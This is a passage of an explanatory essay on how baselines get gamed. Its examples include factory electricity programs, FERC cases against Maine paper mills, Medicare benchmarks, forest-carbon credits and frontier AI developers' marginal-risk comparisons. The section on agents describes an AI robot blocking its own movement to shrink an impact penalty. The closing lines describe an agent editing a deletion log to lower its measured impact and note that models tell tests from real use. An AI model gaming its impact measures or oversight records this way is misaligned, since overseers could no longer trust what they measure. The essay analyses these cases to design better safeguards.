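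A permanent saving does no better. If the factory uses one unit less every month from now on, it earns p only once, because from the second month the baseline includes the saving. With a fixed baseline, it would earn p every month, which is worth p/(1 − δ), or 20p, so the factory again gets 5% of what it should. Using the average of the last 12 months as the baseline helps somewhat, because a one-month saving then keeps about 27% of its value.

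The factory also has a reason to waste electricity before the program starts. Using an extra unit in the month before the first payment raises the first baseline by one unit, which is worth δp, or $95. If wasting the unit costs $60, the factory profits by $35. Fixing the baseline permanently at that month's level would remove the ratchet effect, but each wasted unit would then earn the factory $100 a month for as long as the program lasts.

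| Baseline | Value of saving one unit for one month | Value of wasting one unit just before the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The previous month's use | $5 | $95 |
| Use in the month before the program, permanently | $100 | $1,900 |

Many real programs pay for reductions and charge nothing for increases. If such a program uses the previous month as the baseline, a factory that has always averaged 100 units a month could alternate between 110 and 90. It would collect $2,000 every second month without lowering its average use.

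### Paper mills that bought more electricity

New England's grid operator paid large customers to use less electricity from the grid than their baseline. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, brought cases against two paper mills in Maine, Rumford Paper and Lincoln Paper and Tissue. It also pursued a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, and its managing partner, Richard Silkman.

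Both mills normally generated much of their own electricity. According to FERC, they cut back their generators during the days that set their first baseline and bought the difference from the grid. Afterwards they ran the generators as usual and collected payments for the apparent reduction. In an invented example, a mill needs 50 megawatts, generates 40 and buys 10. If it generates only 10 while the operator is setting the baseline, it buys 40. When it returns to generating its usual 40, it seems to have cut its purchases by 30 megawatts.

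New data should have corrected the baseline, but the operator left out any day on which it had accepted a customer's offer to reduce electricity use. That rule makes sense as protection against the ratchet effect, but FERC found that participants made offers at the lowest permitted price so that the operator would nearly always accept them and the inflated baseline would stay in place. The rule had much the same effect as the permanent baseline in the table.

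Rumford settled in 2013, agreeing to pay a $10 million penalty and repay about $2.8 million. FERC ordered penalties of $5 million for Lincoln, $7.5 million for the consultancy and $1.25 million for Silkman. These three contested the orders in federal court, arguing among other things that they had no fair notice that the rules prohibited what they did. Their argument raises a real difficulty, because a mill may run its generator as little as it likes. The enforcers therefore had to show why it had cut back, and a baseline formula doesn't record the reason.

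### Medicare's moving target

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, has a similar problem with doctors and hospitals. Under its Shared Savings Program, groups of doctors and hospitals receive a share of the savings if their patients cost less than a benchmark. When the program began, the benchmark was based on spending on the group's own patients in the three years before its contract, weighted 10%, 30% and 60%. Each new contract reset the benchmark based on spending during the previous contract.

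Douven, McGuire and McWilliams (2015), in *Avoiding Unintended Incentives in ACO Payment Models*, argued that these rules weakened the incentive to save and could even encourage higher spending. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a group keeps half of its savings and spends an extra dollar in the last year of a three-year contract. It loses 50 cents of that year's bonus. The next benchmark rises by 60 cents in each of three years, and half of that comes back to the group:

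0.5 × 0.60 × 3 = $0.90

The group is 40 cents ahead, before counting what Medicare paid it for the extra care. With equal weights, the extra dollar would return 0.5 × ⅓ × 3 = 50 cents, which cancels the 50-cent loss. Equal weights would therefore remove the reward for overspending in the last year, but the group would still gain nothing by saving.

These incentives don't show that groups padded their spending. A group may have little control over what its patients cost, and it can't be sure it will want another contract. Still, Medicare has changed the rules several times. It weights the three years equally in renewed contracts, and benchmarks now also depend on spending in the surrounding region. For contracts that start in 2024 or later, Medicare adds part of a group's earlier savings back to its benchmark. It also bases part of the yearly update on a growth forecast made in advance, which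 the groups' savings can't lower.

### Forests that nobody was about to cut

Sellers of forest-carbon credits have more control over the baseline. A project developer protects a forest and sells a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that this keeps out of the air. The number of credits depends on how much forest people would have cleared without the project. For years, developers forecast that amount themselves, within rules set by a certifying body, and a higher forecast gave them more credits to sell. Buyers had little reason to object, since a larger supply of credits lowered the price.

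*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared the deforestation forecasts of 12 projects with synthetic controls built from similar areas without a project. The forecasts were consistently higher than the actual deforestation in the controls. West and colleagues (2023) studied 26 project sites in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the projects with enough public information, they estimated that only 5.4 million of 89 million expected credits, about 6%, represented real reductions.

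Part of the gap arose because deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell as the early projects were getting started, so forecasts based on earlier years were too high even when developers made them in good faith. But the seller gains from a forecast that is too high and has no reason to correct it.

Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that the 2023 study used unsuitable data on forest loss, matched the projects to poor controls and made calculation errors, and that these faults biased it against finding any effect. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared 40 projects in nine countries with similar patches of forest elsewhere and found 47% less deforestation in the projects during their first five years.

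A project can reduce clearing and still sell credits mostly for forest that would have survived without it. Suppose people would have cleared 100 hectares without the project and cleared 53 with it. If the seller forecast that 500 hectares would be cleared without the project, it gets credits for 447 hectares, but the project saved only 47 of them, or 11%. The dispute over methods leaves the effect of any single project uncertain. The 6% figure may well be too low, but it would have to be far too low for most of the credits to be real.

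In 2023 Verra, the largest certifying body, introduced a method under which it supplies the regional deforestation data and developers no longer make their own forecasts.

### An agent that ties its own hands

An AI agent that is penalized for departing from a baseline benefits if that baseline is favorable. Stuart Armstrong examined one way an agent might get a favorable baseline in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) and a companion post. He used attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could pursue other goals after its action and after a noop (doing nothing).

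In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The other goal, reaching a red button, is worth γⁿ when the robot is n steps away. Any step toward or away from the red button changes this value and adds to the penalty. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 steps of the red one. A 46-step detour stays at least 7 steps away from it. The robot can also block itself from moving south for a while without using up a turn. It would need to move south to get onto the red button, but not to take the direct route to the blue one.

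The table shows this calculation with illustrative values: a γ of 0.8 and a block of 14 turns. The robot starts and ends 7 steps from the red button.

| Plan | Total penalty | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct route | 2(γ³ − γ⁷) | 0.60 |
| Detour | 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) | 0.42 |
| Block, then direct route | γ⁷ − γ¹⁵ | 0.17 |

The block puts the red button 15 turns away, and the robot receives one penalty for this. After that, walking past the red button adds no further penalty. Wherever the robot stands, it would have to wait for the block to end, so a step and a noop leave it the same number of turns from the red button. The robot takes the same route to the blue button as before and has the same effect on everything else, but its penalty is less than a third as large.

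Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Oddly, this robot restricts a choice it was never going to make, since it has no reason to press the red button. It gains from this only because the penalty depends on what it could have done.

Armstrong traced the incentive to the deviation measure rather than to the stepwise baseline. He found the same incentive with the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, which don't start afresh at every step. Attainable utility is calculated as the best the agent could do from each state with the actions available to it. If the agent removes one of those actions, the result changes, and so does the penalty.

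Suppose instead that the penalty depends only on the states being compared, like a count of files. With the starting-state or initial inaction baseline, the agent's choices don't affect the baseline, so the penalty is an ordinary function of the current state. With the stepwise baseline, the previous state determines the baseline, so the penalty is a function of the previous and current states, as reward functions often are. The penalty doesn't depend on which actions are available in either case, so the agent gains nothing by removing one. By the same reasoning, relative reachability should be vulnerable, because it depends on which states the agent could reach.

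Armstrong noted, however, that a designer could keep the list of actions the same and describe the blocked robot as being in a different state, one in which moving south does nothing. The robot would then be formally time-consistent but would still block itself. A proof of time consistency is therefore weak reassurance unless it covers the ways an agent can physically limit itself, such as locking a door and throwing away the key.

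Penalties on an agent's own abilities may also fail to cover other agents it creates, a problem discussed in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*.

### Fixing the null in a contract

People who operate agents can game a baseline too, if their costs depend on it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes that an agent pay an insurance charge before each action with outside effects:

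charge = risk of loss if the agent acts − risk of loss if it takes a safe default

A negative result counts as zero, so the agent earns nothing by reducing risk. An operator who could choose the default after seeing the charge would pick a dangerous one, which makes almost any action look cheap. The contract therefore names the default for each kind of action in advance. It is the action that serves the same intention with the least outside commitment:

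| Intended action | Safe default |
| --- | --- |
| Send an email | Save a draft |
| Pay an invoice | Prepare the payment for approval |
| Delete a database table | Record the proposed deletion without carrying it out |

An operator might also split a large action into small ones. The proposal prevents this by charging for growth in the agent's total exposure. If E is the exposure so far and Φ(E) is the charge for that total, an action that adds ΔE incurs a charge of Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E). When the charges are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did in the section on delayed effects, so only the final total matters. If Φ(E) is E²/1,000 dollars and exposure starts at zero, one payment of $1,000 incurs $1,000 in charges, and so do ten payments of $100.

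This holds only if the insurer adds up everything in one account. If the ten payments were spread over ten accounts, they would cost $10 each, or $100 in all. The proposal leaves this to contract design. An insurer would have to combine accounts under common control, use rolling time periods, and keep operators from relabeling an action or routing it through another agent.

Even with a named default, a baseline can hide harm that an agent has already set in motion, as a stepwise baseline can, because the default's outcome depends on the agent's earlier actions. For example, once an agent has cancelled a server's automatic backups, a risky update seems to add less risk, because the server may lose its files anyway. The insurer would have to charge enough for cancelling the backups to make up for this.

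### Judging a model against its rivals

AI developers choose baselines when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Many now look at marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline world. The basic reason, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is that safety frameworks are most valuable for models that do more than match the effectiveness of existing tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to models that anyone can download. Such a model adds very little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

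An estimate of marginal risk depends on what counts as already available. Alaga and Chen (2025) raised this question in *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the main alternatives. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

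Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% without modern AI, each new model adds half a percentage point, and the rule forbids any release that adds more than one point.

| After release | Total risk | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.0% | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Every release passes with the post-AI baseline, but the third fails with the pre-AI baseline. In general, if each release may add as much as m to the risk, n releases may add as much as nm. In the ratchet effect, the factory's savings lowered its next baseline and gave it a reason to save less. Here the result is the opposite, because each risky model raises the next baseline and makes the following model look safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites Alaga and Chen for the worry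 that risk could rise gradually and unnoticed in this way.

Several developers can also each justify their own risk by pointing to the others. In the comments on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS*, one participant reasons that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another disagrees, giving the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% risk of causing disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and if one developer stopped, it would fall to 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 3.2 points, about a thirty-first of the total, so all three could stay under a 5-point limit even though disaster was almost certain.

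### The case for comparing

Measuring risk against competitors can still be justified. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the practice but accepts that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, and easier to estimate than total risk. If a dangerous capability is freely available from one company, another company's expensive safeguards against it may not make anyone safer, and may put the careful company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) further argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would determine the pace of development and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

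Whether this reasoning holds depends on the harm. Williams and colleagues list what would have to be true for weaker safeguards at one company to leave the risk of misuse unchanged:

- Bad actors know about the competitor's riskier model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using both models together.

They consider the last condition unlikely and the other two questionable. The argument is even weaker for accidents, because bad medical advice harms more people as more users receive it. For loss of control, they note that if one model carries a 1% chance of disaster, a second could double that chance.

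A company would also need to know how capable its rival's model is and how good its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues doubt that it could. Companies have trouble assessing their own models, and they keep some safeguards secret. Errors in the assessment are also likely to favor the company making it, as with the choice among ten baselines at the start of this section.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports marginal thresholds for risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But it warns that if developers also include in the baseline the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

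Other industries use comparisons differently. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. That comparison can only raise standards. They remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### What the frameworks allow

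Williams and colleagues found explicit or implied references to competitors' models in six developers' frameworks. The table gives Anthropic's current rule and the latest available wording for the others.

| Developer | Date | How other models affect the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It may justify going ahead partly by its low marginal risk, with extra disclosure and approval |
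| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
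| Amazon | February 2025 | It looks for material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Meta's test is the easiest to defeat. If two models can each enable the same attack, the attack would still occur with one and without the other, so neither model counts as critical. This rule has the same problem as the example of the three developers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions to such a change. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't stop it, because two companies that each stay slightly more protective than the least careful one can still lower their safeguards as it lowers its own. The wording may soon change. OpenAI said in August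 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework to its new model in September.

Anthropic's earlier policy also let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Otherwise, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The version that Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December uses both kinds of baseline. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons depends on what a team could do with a model that it could otherwise do only by recruiting a leading specialist.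 A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise".

When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it compares itself with today's competitors. If it finds that the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must publish what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards, how this affected its decision, the benefits, and what it has done to seek regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. This lets readers see a buildup of risk that a post-AI baseline would hide, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop it.

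Some of Anthropic's commitments use the comparison with competitors to raise standards. If all competitors with highly capable models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay its own models until it has done so. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will require a strong safety argument before proceeding. Both depend on strong or clear evidence about competitors, which is often missing.

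According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers compare their model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. That is reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. They found it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety measures.

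### What the remedies cost

A baseline fixed in advance prevents the ratchet effect and stops anyone from choosing a method after seeing the results. It should come from records that predate the program's announcement. However, a fixed baseline goes out of date, as the Amazon forecasts did. A baseline of 2023 AI will also become harder to measure as fewer people remember how to work with that year's tools. The contract can allow updates that track something the measured party cannot influence, such as the weather or deforestation across a whole region.

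Another remedy is to set each party's benchmark partly or wholly from others' results. If the factory's baseline were the average use of 20 factories last month, including its own, saving one unit would lower next month's baseline by only a twentieth of a unit. The factory would keep p(1 − 0.95/20), or about 95% of p. If the average excluded the factory, it would keep all of p. The drawback is that parties can choose whether to join. Lyu, Chernew and McWilliams (2023) found that after Medicare began to use regional spending in its benchmarks, participation shifted toward providers whose spending was already low for their region, and who could earn a bonus without changing anything.

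This remedy also fails when everybody gets worse together. A post-AI baseline is set largely by others' outcomes, which keeps a developer from inflating its own record but lowers the standard it must meet whenever a rival does worse. For release decisions, a fixed baseline seems better as the main test, with the comparison to current models reported beside it.

Randomized holdouts are units or periods chosen by lottery to go without the treatment. They prevent the party that benefits from choosing the comparison. If New England's grid operator had picked its baseline days at random after the fact, a mill would have had to waste money all year to inflate them. The drawback is that some people go without a useful service, and they may refuse, as METR's developers did. The seller can also neglect the holdout group to make its product look better, so the seller should not know which units are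 in that group or be responsible for serving them. For an AI agent, the measured periods should look like any others, because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes.

Independent measurement is the remaining safeguard, and its reliability depends on who pays for it. Forest projects had auditors, but the project developers hired them. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers with a financial interest in the company and lets its trust veto the choice of reviewer. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, though the trust can request a review at other times. Even a well-chosen reviewer of one company can't check a claim about its competitors. That would take a body that could run the same tests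 on every major developer's models and see the safeguards that developers now keep secret.

The server's owner needs a much simpler safeguard, which is to keep the log of deleted files on a machine that the agent cannot reach. If the agent can edit the log, it can lower its measured impact without deleting fewer files.
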